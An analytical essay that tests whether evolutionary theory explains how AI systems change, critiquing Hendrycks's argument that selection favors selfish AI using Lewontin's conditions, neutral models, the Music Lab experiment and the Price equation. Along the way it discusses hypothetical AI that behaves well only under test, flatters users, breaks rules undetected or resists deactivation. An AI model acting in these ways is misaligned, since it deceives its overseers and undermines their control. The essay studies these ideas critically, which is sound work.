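# Does Generalized Darwinism Explain How AI Changes, or Only Redescribe It?

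## The Darwinian argument about AI and how to question it

Generalized Darwinism is the view that variation, inheritance and selection explain change in any population of varied, replicating things, living or not. Biologists, philosophers, economists and scholars of culture have argued about it for decades. More recently, some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have applied it to AI systems, arguing that natural selection acts on them and will favor selfish or deceptive ones. If they are right, one careful company can do little to prevent this, because less careful competitors will supply the systems that spread.

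People choose which AI systems to build, buy and copy, and we can describe those choices without mentioning Darwin. A firm releases a chatbot that pleases its customers, the customers pay, and other firms release something similar. An evolutionary account of these events might identify a cause that this description misses, or it might only repeat the description with "fitness" in place of "sales". To tell which, we need to know what natural selection requires.

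### Lewontin's three conditions

Natural selection is change in a population that comes about because members with some traits leave more copies or successors than members without them. The geneticist Richard Lewontin wrote what Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, considers perhaps the most commonly cited summary of how it works. According to Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, Darwin's scheme comes down to three principles:

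1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behavior (variation).
2. Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments (differential fitness).
3. Parents and offspring correlate in how much each contributes to future generations (heritable fitness; writers who apply the scheme outside biology often speak of "retention").

While all three hold, the population will evolve. Lewontin illustrates how little this takes with an experiment by Spiegelman and his colleagues on RNA, a molecule related to DNA. They mixed the building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies it and added a strand to copy. Copying errors produced variants, one of which resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, the original strand doubled every 4.1 minutes and the resistant one every 2.0 minutes. At those rates, a mixture that starts with equal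 numbers of both will contain about 1,450 resistant strands for every original one after 41 minutes, provided the building blocks don't run out. Without the chemical, both strands doubled every minute, so their proportions would stay the same.

Lewontin points out that his principles specify no mechanism of inheritance, so the correlation between parents and offspring can arise from culture as well as from genes. The principles also don't require competition for scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria with more food than they can eat are still under selection if one divides faster. Similarly, products in a market could be under selection even when all of them are growing, if some grow faster than others.

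The wording of the third principle matters, because Lewontin's two versions set different conditions. The 1970 version requires a correlation in fitness between parents and offspring. The 1985 version, quoted in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, requires offspring to resemble their parents in their traits. A new chatbot may share its predecessor's code, training data and tone of voice but not its popularity, because rivals and tastes have changed. That lineage meets the 1985 condition but not the 1970 one. The chapter also reads Lewontin's summary as a conditional statement that *if* a population has these features, it will evolve, so anyone applying it must still show that a given population has them.

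Lewontin's principles apply in theory to genes, cells, populations, species and ecosystems, but in 1970 he found almost no direct evidence of selection on units other than the individual organism. He thought it remarkable that biologists accepted the idea so widely without such evidence.

### From organisms to economies

In "Universal Darwinism" (1983), the biologist Richard Dawkins argued that only Darwinian selection can even in principle explain adaptive complexity, the intricate fit of living things to their surroundings. He was writing about life, wherever it occurs, and in a later talk, Edge's *This Is My Vision Of "Life"*, he conjectures that any life elsewhere in the universe "will be Darwinian life". *Darwin Machines, Universal Darwinism* rightly treats the claims that economies, sciences or individual minds are also Darwinian as separate hypotheses. Economists took up the first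 of these. In *Why we need a generalized Darwinism*, Hodgson and Knudsen (2006) hold that there is no alternative to variation, selection and inheritance for explaining complex systems of varied, replicating entities, in nature or in society. Aldrich, Hodgson and colleagues (2008), in *In defence of generalized Darwinism*, add that critics confuse generalization with analogy. On their view, the same abstract principles can describe populations of firms and populations of finches even if firms do not resemble finches.

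Two cautions come from people sympathetic to the project. *Why we need a generalized Darwinism* acknowledges in its abstract that the principles are "never sufficient on their own", so an explanation also needs the particular causes in each case. Economists still dispute how much the principles add once those causes are supplied. In *Universal Darwinism*, a talk for the Cambridge Philosophical Society, the philosopher Tim Lewens (2021) explains the strong appeal of Dawkins's position and tests it on cases that include machine learning. He agrees that adaptation always needed some interplay of variation and selection at some point in a system's history. But he finds important differences between adaptation through reproduction and adaptation in systems that reconfigure themselves, such as neural networks, and concludes that the position holds only if it is hedged or read loosely.

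Foresight also complicates the argument. The book chapter *Universal Selection Theory* describes the process Dawkins had in mind as cumulative *blind* variation and selection. AI developers are not blind in that sense, since they try things they expect to work. Hodgson and Knudsen deny that human intention is a barrier to Darwinian explanation, and they may well be right. But anyone who extends the argument from lions to software has to explain what intention changes.

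### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, applied this reasoning to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). The paper is mainly about future AI agents, systems that pursue open-ended goals with little supervision. His premises are that natural selection "may be a dominant force in AI development" and that evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior. He infers from them that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

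He supports the first premise by taking Lewontin's conditions in turn. He expects variation because there will be many AI agents. Many developers will make gradual progress, rather than one system leaping ahead overnight, and armies, companies and private users will all adapt systems to their own needs. He considers retention easy to satisfy because any similarity between one generation and the next is enough. Developers copy systems, modify earlier versions and imitate rivals, and even when they train a system from scratch, they reuse architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. He defines fitness as a system's degree of propagation, and some AI systems will plainly be more widespread, copied or imitated than others.

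Hendrycks argues that selection is then certain, and only its strength is in question. Selection is stronger if AI systems adapt quickly, if there are many different ones, and if economic or international competition is fierce. He emphasizes speed because many generations of software could pass within minutes.

In the second premise, Hendrycks defines selfish behavior as behavior that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. Lions that kill cubs fathered by other males are selfish in this sense, because the lionesses then mate again and bear the killers' young. Among AI agents, those with fewer constraints can have an advantage. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has every option open to an agent told never to break it, and a few more. It may seldom use the extra options, but it does better when breaking the law is advantageous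 and goes undetected, so firms under pressure adopt it. Developers who build altruistic agents do not solve the problem, because others will build less altruistic ones and outcompete them.

Cooperation is also common in biology, and Hendrycks considers whether the mechanisms that produce it would protect people from AI. He thinks most of them could backfire. Natural selection can favor helping relatives, but an AI system's nearest relatives, in terms of shared information, are other AI systems. Reciprocity works between parties that need each other, and people may have little to offer a system that outperforms them at everything.

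Hendrycks hedges this argument. He says natural selection "may" dominate, and calls his scenario of humans losing control hypothetical and far from certain. He allows that altruistic AI systems might turn out to be the fittest, or that humans might forever control which systems are fittest, though he considers both unlikely by default. He also writes that unprecedented global and economic coordination could prevent competitive struggles and "thwart natural selection".

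That last remark fits awkwardly with Lewontin's conditions, which don't include scarcity or struggle. If an agreement only made the industry less fiercely competitive, selection would continue as long as some systems spread faster than others. To thwart selection in Lewontin's sense, coordination would have to even out those rates. It could also change the direction of selection without stopping it, for instance by making honest systems the ones that buyers can find and trust.

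The argument is generally weaker on the direction of change than on whether change will occur. Lewontin's conditions imply that a population will change, but not that it will become more selfish. Hendrycks expects selfishness to spread because an unconstrained agent has more options, but extra options are an advantage only if the agent can usually avoid discovery and the penalties for discovery are small. He also lists real usefulness, accuracy and efficiency among the traits that help a system spread. Which traits win depends on what buyers, regulators and rivals can observe in a particular market.

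Hendrycks also uses his key terms too broadly. His examples of selfish behavior include systems that automate a task and leave people jobless, systems charming enough that people grow attached to them, and systems that help developers build less interpretable successors. With a definition this broad, "influential AI systems will be selfish" is partly true already and not very surprising. His notion of natural selection is just as broad. It covers developers who pick the best of several models, though this might seem to be artificial selection, like dog breeding. His reason is that developers under competitive pressure pick what keeps them competitive, so "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". Read that way, the first premise comes close to the observation that AI is a competitive industry.

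The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich have since replied to the argument, and a 2026 exchange about "evolvable AI" covered related questions. Both sides of such disputes need a way to decide whether evolutionary language explains how AI changes or only redescribes it.

### Explanation and redescription

Hendrycks writes that Internet Explorer lost its users because it became incompatible with many websites, showed people errors and broken pages, and got a reputation for being slow and insecure, while rivals such as Chrome offered tabs and pop-up blockers. This is a causal explanation, and probably a good one. He then describes Chrome as more successful at propagating its information. Readers would know why Chrome won without that description, so here the Darwinian sentence redescribes the facts without adding a cause.

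A table in the same paper lists ten kinds of thing that evolve, from organisms to car designs, with a line for each on what makes the successful ones succeed. Among musical genres, the more "original, resonant, or popular" ones tend to gain more listeners. The part about popularity could hardly be false, since a popular genre is one that many people listen to. Among legal systems, the fairer and more efficient ones tend to survive. A historian could check this claim against the legal systems that lasted, and it could be part of an explanation because it could easily have been false.

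So an explanation should name causes. In an appendix, Hendrycks follows Godfrey-Smith in giving a stricter version of Lewontin's conditions. For a trait to evolve by natural selection, individuals with more of it must leave more information behind, partly *because of* the trait. Suppose that the most widely used chatbot is also the most flattering. If people use it because it came free with their phones, flattery didn't make it popular, but a count of users won't show that. One would have to find out whether the same chatbot would lose users without the flattery.

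An explanation should also rule some outcomes out. The biologist John Maynard Smith (1972), in *On Evolution*, asked how far Darwinism meets the philosopher Karl Popper's demand that a scientific theory be falsifiable. He concluded that several kinds of observation could in principle refute the modern version. The AI argument should face the same demand. Someone can say that selection favored flattery if flattering systems gain users, or that it favored bluntness if those systems lose users to blunter ones of equal price and ability. A theory that fits both results does not predict which one will occur.

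Matthen and Ariew (2002) observe that the everyday notion of fitness, an organism's overall competitive advantage traceable to heritable traits, is merely comparative. It ranks variants but cannot predict or explain how large the resulting change will be. The RNA experiment avoids this problem because it includes doubling times. Hendrycks's first premise avoids it less easily, because "dominant" implies magnitude and the three conditions hold just as well where selection is weak.

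Finally, an explanation should add something that a rival account does not. The obvious rival is an incentive account, which explains changes in AI by what firms, states and users gain from their choices. Suppose an industry has only one company and one model, and the staff notice that flattery keeps subscribers and adjust the model accordingly. The public ends up with flattering AI although no variant has displaced another. A selection account of the real industry adds something if it leads us to expect what the incentive account would not, such as a trait that spreads although no developer wanted or noticed it.

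Redescription can be useful because a shared vocabulary can help people see where to look, and a biologist may spot a pattern in software that a programmer would miss. But redescription is a poor basis for a forecast. If we already know that firms try to win customers, calling this natural selection doesn't help us predict what will happen.

### Flattery and deception as a test case

Selfishness in Hendrycks's sense is too broad to test directly. He also gives grounds for a narrower claim that is easier to test, which is that *competition will spread AI systems that flatter or deceive their users*. Researchers can measure how much a system flatters and count its users, and the incentive account offers an obvious rival explanation for why such systems would spread.

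Hendrycks gives two arguments for the claim. The first is that appearing useful, like being useful, makes a product more likely to be adopted. People who train AI systems reward them for answers that people think are right, so where people are mistaken or vain, the systems are rewarded for agreeing with them. The result could be a "yes man" that tells users what they want to hear at the expense of their long-term interests. The second argument is that in a large population of AI systems, a few may be able to behave well under test and badly afterward, much as Volkswagen's cars cut their emissions only during emissions tests. Operators will shut down the systems that look dangerous and keep those few, so the deceptive trait becomes more common.

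Customers judge the system in one of these routes and testers in the other, and customers who enjoy flattery may still be furious to discover a lie. The flattery route also treats two processes as one. Buyers who prefer one product to another are choosing among existing systems, while trainers who reward agreement are changing a single system, which has not yet outcompeted any other. Evidence for one process is not necessarily evidence for the other.

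Anyone who hears that natural selection will fill the world with flattering machines can put the following questions to the claim, roughly in this order:

1. Does "fitter" mean anything more than "more widespread so far"?
2. Did flattery become more common because flattering systems displaced others, or because developers changed the systems they had?
3. Would any pattern of change fail to count as selection, on the definition in use?
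4. Do AI systems, and the firms that make them, stay the same for long enough to be sorted?
5. What do firms and AI systems carry forward from one generation to the next?
6. How strongly do real markets reward the better variant and remove the worse?
7. How did memetics, an earlier attempt to extend Darwin to culture, turn out?
8. What is left of the argument after one restates it in terms of incentives?
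9. What would we observe if selection were at work that we would not observe if incentives alone were, and does the record of AI systems contain it?

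## Testing whether "fitness" means more than success

If "the fittest AI systems" means the ones that spread the most, then the prediction that the fittest systems will spread is a tautology, because whichever systems spread will count as the fittest. Anyone who argues about AI in terms of fitness therefore has to mean more by "fitness" than success so far.

### The charge against Darwin

Long before anyone applied Darwin's theory to AI, critics complained that "survival of the fittest" was circular. The phrase was Herbert Spencer's, and Darwin added it to later editions of *On the Origin of Species*. If "the fittest" just means whoever survived, the phrase doesn't explain why they survived.

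Karl Popper, who gave the complaint its prestige, called natural selection a metaphysical research program in 1974. *Is Darwinism a Metaphysical Research Program?* (Dolbeault, 2024) explains that he meant a framework that guides scientists but that they can hardly test. He didn't intend this as an insult, and he accepted that species had evolved. But he thought biologists struggle to measure how well adapted a species is without looking at whether it survived. They are tempted to explain survival by adaptation and then define adaptation as survival, which makes the theory "almost tautological". He also imagined explorers finding exactly three species of bacteria on Mars. A Darwinian would conclude that only those three were well enough adjusted to survive, and would conclude much the same if the explorers had found one species or none.

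Two years later the ecologist Robert Peters argued that the theory of evolution and several principles of ecology were tautologies that could classify observations but not predict them.

Popper took back part of the charge in 1978. The NCSE, an American organization that defends the teaching of evolution, reads his statement "I have changed my mind about the testability and logical status" of the theory as an admission that he had been wrong. Dolbeault thinks he conceded less. Popper's testable version of the theory left out sexual selection, the process that favors traits such as the peacock's tail because they win mates. He thought known cases of sexual selection refuted this narrow version as a universal claim. He still considered the broader version, which biologists use, hard to test. Dolbeault's reading fits the details better, but on either reading Popper came to accept that one can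 state the theory without circularity. Whether a Darwinian claim is circular therefore depends on how its author states it.

### Fitness as a propensity

The philosophers Susan Mills and John Beatty gave the standard reply in 1979. They proposed that fitness is a *propensity*, a tendency to survive and reproduce that comes from an organism's traits and environment. An organism can be fit without having offspring, just as a lump of sugar is soluble even if nobody puts it in water. If lightning kills one of two identical twins in a forest and the other goes on to have children, their success differs greatly. But they were equally fit, because they had the same traits in the same environment.

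On this view, "the fitter variant spread" can be false, because the fitter variant may have had bad luck. "Fitter variants tend to spread" is still close to a definition, but "dark moths are fitter than light ones in sooty woods" is a claim about moths that could have turned out wrong.

Millstein (2016), in *Probability in Biology*, defends a definition of fitness that includes several details people often leave out. Fitness rests on heritable physical traits and belongs to organisms or types in a particular environment and population, over a specified number of generations. An AI system's fitness would need similar qualifications, so a claim that flattery is fit would have to specify the market and the period. A flattering assistant might do well among lonely teenagers but badly among tax lawyers, or do well for a month but badly over five years if people tire of praise.

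Saying that a chatbot spread because it had a propensity to spread seems no better than saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", an explanation Molière mocked. To the objection that "propensity" is only a label, the philosopher Elliott Sober answers that fitness has both sources and consequences, and that biologists can study either. The sources are the features of organisms and their surroundings that produce differences in fitness, and the consequences are the survival and reproduction that follow from those differences. We can guess that speed helps a zebra without counting zebras, because we know that lions hunt them.

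Bernard Kettlewell used both approaches in his work on peppered moths. He tried to measure whether dark moths died more often than light ones, and he placed moths on dark and light tree trunks to see which predators would find. Dark moths did better in polluted woods and worse in clean ones, and the likely reason was camouflage. If Kettlewell had only counted moths, he could have said that dark ones were becoming more common, but he would have had little idea whether that would continue once the air was clean.

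Brady raises a harder objection in *Natural Selection and the Criteria by Which a Theory Is Judged*. He accepts that natural selection is not a tautology once the theory recognizes causal interaction between organism and environment. But he argues that most recent critics already knew this and were objecting to the theory in its operational form, where the concepts of adaptation and fitness may be impossible to falsify. The same problem could arise with AI. If a flattering assistant fails, a defender of the theory can always say it was the wrong kind of flattery. The propensity definition doesn't prevent this, and the only protection is to decide how to measure the trait before looking at which assistants succeeded.

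### Which of Hendrycks's claims are circular?

Hendrycks defines fitness as degree of propagation, which invites the objection that fitness means no more than success. He argues that AI systems will differ in fitness because some will spread more than others, but under this definition the two claims are the same. The definition also counts luck as fitness. If two identical assistants ended up with different numbers of users, the more popular one would be fitter. The stricter, causal condition in his appendix would exclude this case, but the definition in the main text does not.

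His list of traits that might raise fitness is much better. Most of its claims are not circular, because someone could measure the trait without counting users.

| Claim | Circular? | Measuring the trait without counting users |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that propagate more are fitter | Yes, by definition | Impossible |
| Products with more demand spread further and faster | Yes, if "demand" means sales | Find out what buyers would pay before the launch |
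| Useful systems are more likely to win adoption | No | Give people tasks to do with and without the system |
| Systems that only appear useful can also win adoption | No | Compare people's ratings of the system with the results they got |
| Systems that are hard to deactivate stay in use | No | Time how long an operator needs to remove the system |

Self-preservation is a special case because Hendrycks says that an AI which does not preserve itself is less likely to propagate "by definition", but the definition does not guarantee this. If self-preservation means resisting deactivation, buyers might well prefer a system they can switch off, and that system would spread further. If it means lasting a long time, the claim can still fail. Annual plants die every year and cover whole fields, and a company might retire each of its models after six months while basing a dozen new ones on it. In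 a more careful supporting example, Hendrycks compares a system that is simple to deactivate with one that is tightly integrated into daily operations, and expects operators to shut down the first. This is a quite plausible causal claim, and it would be stronger without the appeal to definition.

The meaning of "fit" also shifts when he compares AI systems with people. He discusses processing speed, memory and the ability to learn, and concludes that AI systems will be "more capable and fit than humans". These are capabilities, and capable systems don't always propagate. IBM retired its chess computer Deep Blue, one of his own examples, soon after it beat the world champion in 1997. Capability might raise fitness in his sense, but that claim needs an argument about who would copy the capable system and why.

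### Comparing the winner with chance

A claim about fitness that avoids circularity can go through four steps:

1. Name the trait, and settle how to measure it.
2. Estimate how much advantage it gives, from something other than the spread that it is supposed to explain. An experiment with a few thousand users will do.
3. Work out what would happen if the trait gave no advantage at all.
4. Compare the actual outcome with both predictions.

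The third step requires a *neutral model*, in which no variant has an advantage and any differences in success come from chance and copying. Without it, people tend to assume that a very successful variant must have had a large advantage.

Suppose two equally good assistants, A and B, start with one user each. Every newcomer picks an earlier user at random and adopts the assistant that person uses. The first newcomer adopts A with probability 1/2. If that happens, two of the three users have A, so the second newcomer adopts A with probability 2/3. The chance that both adopt A is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance that both adopt B is also 1/3, which leaves a 1/3 chance that they choose different assistants.

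The same is true for any number of newcomers. Each particular order of arrivals in which *k* of *n* newcomers join A has probability *k*!(*n* − *k*)!/(*n* + 1)!, and there are *n*!/(*k*!(*n* − *k*)!) such orders, so the probability that exactly *k* join A is 1/(*n* + 1), whatever *k* is. As the market grows, the distribution of A's final share approaches a uniform one, so the share is as likely to fall between 90% and 100% as between 45% and 55%. A and B each have a 10% chance of ending with more than 90% of the market, so there is a 20% chance that one of them does, even though the products are equally good.

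Once the market has 10,000 users, further random copying will typically move the shares by half a percentage point or less. To anyone who arrived late, the leader's position would seem secure rather than lucky, and commentators would easily find reasons for it.

The 20% figure depends heavily on the starting point. If each assistant begins with 1,000 users, random copying will rarely move the shares more than about three points away from 50%. Users in the model also never switch, so early luck lasts longer than it would for software that people can drop in a minute. A critic who attributes a chatbot's dominance to chance must therefore also show that the market was small when the copying began and that users tend not to switch.

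Now suppose an experiment suggests that flattery gives A an advantage, making a newcomer 10% more likely to copy any given user of A than any given user of B. If both start with 1,000 users, then by the time B has 10,000, A will have about 12,600, or 56% of the market. That is further from 50% than chance would normally take it, so an actual share of 56% would be decent evidence for the effect of flattery. If A's share were 90%, that would be evidence that something else was going on, such as a deal to put A on every new phone. The claim that the more flattering assistant is fitter would fit both results, so we need the estimated size of the advantage to distinguish them. The Price equation is an identity that splits the change in a population's average trait into a selection term and a transmission term. It can't replace this estimate, because it takes the numbers of successors as given.

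Several separate markets would be more informative than one. If five countries each began with one user of each assistant, and people copied only their compatriots, the chance that the same assistant would end above 90% in all five would be about 1 in 50,000. Real countries are a poor approximation because software users do copy people abroad, but an experimenter can keep groups separate.

### The Music Lab experiment

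For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website where visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them for free. To make sure the bands were obscure, they excluded those that toured widely and showed the list to two people who knew popular music well, neither of whom recognized any of them. The experiment had 14,341 participants, most of them recruited from a website popular with American teenagers.

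The experimenters randomly assigned 20% of the participants to an *independent* group, which saw only the names of the bands and songs, and 10% to each of eight "worlds". People in these worlds could also see how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero. The eight worlds were therefore separate runs of the same market, with the same songs and similar audiences.

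Salganik and colleagues used a song's popularity in the independent group as their measure of its quality. This is the second step of the procedure above, since it estimates each song's advantage from people who could not follow others' choices. They ran the experiment twice. In the first run, with 7,149 participants, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each person. In the second, with 7,192, people in the eight worlds saw the songs in a single column, with the most downloaded at the top.

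In both runs, success was more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. A song's market share also differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the independent group, so success was less predictable. Both effects were larger in the second run, where popularity was harder to overlook. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the others. Quality poorly predicted how successful even the best songs would be, because their market shares varied the most from world to world.

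The comparison between the groups within each run is strong evidence, because the experimenters randomly assigned who saw the counts. The comparison between the two runs is weaker, because they recruited from different parts of the website and the share of women rose from 36% to 74%, though they doubt that this affected the findings much. A later run with 2,930 people from a different population produced similar results.

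Quality may count for more among AI assistants than among free songs, because a programmer can check whether an assistant's code runs, and nobody can check a taste in music that way. But Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, which have advertising and media attention, than on their website. An app store that ranks assistants by downloads closely resembles their second run. If such a market were rerun many times, I expect a very bad assistant would fail nearly every time, but I am much less confident that the most popular one would be the best, or the most flattering.

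In a follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray*, the experimenters inverted the download counts so that unpopular songs appeared popular and vice versa, then let 12,207 participants choose songs. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, although the reversal did not sustain itself across the market as a whole. Because popularity and quality usually rise together, watching the charts could not have shown how much popularity itself affects people's choices.

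### Selected for what?

The same problem arises for any two traits that occur together. Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini made it the center of their attack on natural selection in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, so the problem is to say which of the two natural selection favored. A breeder can select for one of two linked traits because the breeder has a purpose in mind. Nature has no mind, and Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini claimed that no laws of selection determine which trait was favored either. They concluded that the theory of natural selection cannot explain why organisms have the traits they do.

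Sober replied that causes settle which trait was selected for. An animal would live if its heart pumped silently, but die if its heart thumped without pumping. He had earlier distinguished selection *of* from selection *for* using a child's toy, a tube containing balls of several sizes and shelves with holes. When a child shakes it, only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and those all happen to be green. There is selection *of* green balls, but selection *for* small ones, because their size lets them through the holes. I think Sober is right. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini show that a record of which variants spread may not reveal which trait was responsible, but that is a problem of evidence, which biologists often solve by experiment.

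The distinction matters for one of Hendrycks's historical claims. He says that over the history of AI, "the fittest models have had fewer and fewer safety properties". Deep Blue followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, a later system that taught itself chess and Go, was more versatile and harder to understand. But on his account, developers adopted the newer methods for their performance and gave up transparency to get it. That is selection for performance, which resulted in selection *of* opaque systems. Nothing in this history suggests that developers would keep choosing opaque systems if someone found a way to make high-performing ones transparent.

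If the most popular assistant is also the most useful, the most flattering and the one preinstalled on most phones, its success supports all three explanations equally. Hendrycks's web browser example has the same problem. He notes that Microsoft prevented users from removing Internet Explorer and that some websites required it, so for years the browser's market share was a poor guide to what people thought of its features.

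To separate the traits, someone has to change one and leave the others alone. Suppose the company behind the assistant takes 10,000 users who found it preinstalled and gives half of them, at random, a version with the flattery trained out. If 60% of both groups are still using it three months later, flattery is not what keeps them. If 60% of the flattered group remain and only 50% of the others do, flattery makes a user 1.2 times as likely to stay. The company should repeat the trial among people who installed the assistant themselves, because flattery may matter much more to people who compare products than to people who use whatever is on the phone.

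Such a trial can go wrong if the retraining changes more than the flattery. The blunter version might also be slower or worse at arithmetic, and users would then leave for those reasons instead. So the company would have to test both versions on ordinary tasks first. An outside researcher usually can't run the trial and has to look for events that happened to change one trait, such as a court order that ends a preinstallation deal while the assistant stays the same. These cases are less conclusive than a randomized trial, because rivals may release something new in the same month.

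## Telling selection apart from change within each system

Even if a trial showed that flattery keeps users, AI could have become more flattering without any assistant displacing another. Companies might have retrained every assistant while each kept its existing users.

### Sorting and changing

Levins and Lewontin (1983), in *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, distinguish two ways a population can change. In *transformational* change, the population changes because its members do. Stars as a group age, for example, because every star becomes a red giant, then a white dwarf, and finally burns out. Lamarck thought giraffes got their long necks this way, as each giraffe stretched to reach the treetops and passed the result on to its young. In *variational* change, the members already differ, and the population changes because some types persist while others disappear. On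 Darwin's account, no individual giraffe had to change. Levins and Lewontin regard this kind of explanation as Darwin's break with earlier theories, and they add that, as far as anyone knew, no historical process except the evolution of living things worked this way.

That last claim is hard to accept for markets. If people buy fewer vans and more small cars, the average new car gets smaller even though no car has shrunk.

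Levins and Lewontin also give transformational change some features that retraining an AI system lacks. In the theories they have in mind, such as Freud's and Marx's, internal forces drive a system through a fixed series of stages, and the outside world can only start or delay the process. Retraining has no such fixed order, and outside events can change its direction. For example, a company can make its assistant more flattering in March and less flattering in April because customers complained. Only the core of the distinction is useful for AI, namely whether an average changed because users switched assistants or because the assistants changed.

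Hendrycks conflates selection with change within each system, and not only in his argument about flattery. He writes that web browsers "evolve on a weekly basis by patching bugs". But a patch changes a browser that people already have, whereas the move from Internet Explorer to Chrome was selection between different browsers. The distinction matters in practice for the claim about flattery. If flattering assistants are displacing honest ones, a company that refuses to flatter will lose its users, and the public will get flattery from another company. If companies are instead retraining their own assistants to flatter, each of them can stop, though stopping may hurt its business.

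### Deriving the Price equation

In 1970, George Price published an equation that splits a change in an average into two parts, one due to selection and one due to change within each system. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner 2020) derives it from population shares, and the same steps work for a market of AI assistants.

Suppose assistant *i* starts a period with a share *qᵢ* of all users and a flattery score *zᵢ*. Its growth factor *wᵢ* is its number of users at the end of the period divided by its number at the start. Retraining changes its score by Δ*zᵢ*.

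1. The average growth factor is *w̄* = Σ*qᵢwᵢ*, where Σ means "add up over all the assistants". An assistant that grows faster than average gains share, so its share at the end is *qᵢwᵢ*/*w̄*.
2. The average flattery at the start, weighted by users, is *z̄* = Σ*qᵢzᵢ*. At the end it is Σ*qᵢwᵢ*(*zᵢ* + Δ*zᵢ*)/*w̄*.
3. Subtracting the starting average from the final one, and keeping the Δ*zᵢ* part separate, gives Δ*z̄* = [Σ*qᵢwᵢzᵢ*/*w̄* − *z̄*] + Σ*qᵢwᵢ*Δ*zᵢ*/*w̄*.
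4. The covariance of growth and flattery, Cov(*w*, *z*), is Σ*qᵢwᵢzᵢ* − *w̄z̄*, so the part in square brackets equals Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄*. If E stands for an average over the starting users, the remaining part is E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*.

The result is the Price equation:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*

The covariance part is the *selection term*. It is positive when the more flattering assistants tend to grow faster. It equals the change that would have occurred if users had moved as they did but nobody had retrained the assistants. The other part is the *transmission term*, which adds up the changes within the assistants, with more weight on those that grew.

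### Three assistants

Here is an invented market in which some assistants grow, others shrink, and their makers retrain all of them.

| Assistant | Share at start | Flattery at start | Growth factor | Share at end | Flattery at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 40% | 0.15 |
| B | 30% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 30% | 0.30 |
| C | 20% | 0.6 | 1.5 | 30% | 0.40 |

The average growth factor is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.0, so the market as a whole doesn't grow and *w̄* drops out of the calculation.

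- Average flattery at the start: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.34
- Average flattery at the end: 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.27
- Selection term: (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) − 0.34 = 0.38 − 0.34 = +0.04
- Transmission term: 0.4 × (−0.05) + 0.3 × (−0.1) + 0.3 × (−0.2) = −0.11

Selection raises average flattery by 0.04 and retraining lowers it by 0.11, for a total fall of 0.07. The most flattering assistant grows by half, but a reporter who measured only the average might conclude that customers were avoiding flattering assistants.

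The two terms can also change differently in later periods. Suppose the growth factors stay the same, but the companies never retrain again. Users continue to move to C, and the average climbs to 0.30, 0.32 and 0.35 over the next three periods, ending above where it began. If the companies instead repeat their cuts, the average falls to 0.17 after one more period. The Price equation fits both histories equally well and predicts neither. *A stochastic version of the Price equation* explains that using the equation to predict later periods generally requires further assumptions. A population with two fixed types is an exception, because the average determines the share of each type.

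### How much difference did selection make?

Okasha and Otsuka show in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* that the selection term generally does not equal the difference that selection made to the outcome. They remove one cause, leave everything else alone, and compare the result with what happened.

Without retraining, the assistants would have kept their old scores while users moved between them as they did, and the average would have been 0.38. The actual average was 0.27, so retraining changed it by −0.11, the same as the transmission term. Without selection, all three assistants would have grown at the same rate, and the retrained scores would have averaged 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.245. So selection changed the average by 0.025, less than the selection term of 0.04. The two differences add up to −0.085, but the total change was −0.07.

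The discrepancy of 0.015 comes from an interaction between the two causes. C gained the most users, and its maker also cut its flattery the most, so moving a user to C raised the average by less than it would have at C's old score. The differences add up exactly only if growth and retraining are uncorrelated.

Okasha and Otsuka's method also assumes that an individual's fitness doesn't affect how its offspring differ from it. They consider this realistic in biology, but companies watch their user numbers and react to them. Suppose C's maker cut its flattery because rapid growth had attracted bad press. Had C not grown, it would have kept its score of 0.6, and the average without selection would have been 0.285. Selection would then have *lowered* average flattery by 0.015, because C's growth prompted the cut. The table is compatible with either explanation, so to work out what selection contributed,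 one would have to know why the company retrained its assistant as well as the user counts and flattery scores.

### Why a good fit is no evidence

The derivation assumes little more than that each thing at the end matches exactly one thing at the start and that the trait is a number. Price wanted this generality and applied his framework to apples, among other things. *The Price Equation Since Price* (Mann, 2025) works through the case of a shopper who picks the best of three apples, with qualities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The average quality is 0.5 in the shop and 0.9 in the basket, so the selection term is 0.4. If the shopper bruises every apple while choosing, and each loses 0.05 in quality, the transmission term is −0.05. This is selection in an ordinary sense, but the apples don't reproduce, and the arithmetic gives no reason to expect future apples to be selfish.

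We can even drop the shopper and match one building, 12 meters high, to a lake 10 meters deep, and three buildings, with an average height of 20 meters, to a lake 30 meters deep. The average goes from 20 meters of depth to 18 meters of height, a change of −2. The Price equation splits this into a selection term of +5, because the deep lake has more "offspring", and a transmission term of −7. The sum is correct even though the lakes had nothing to do with the buildings.

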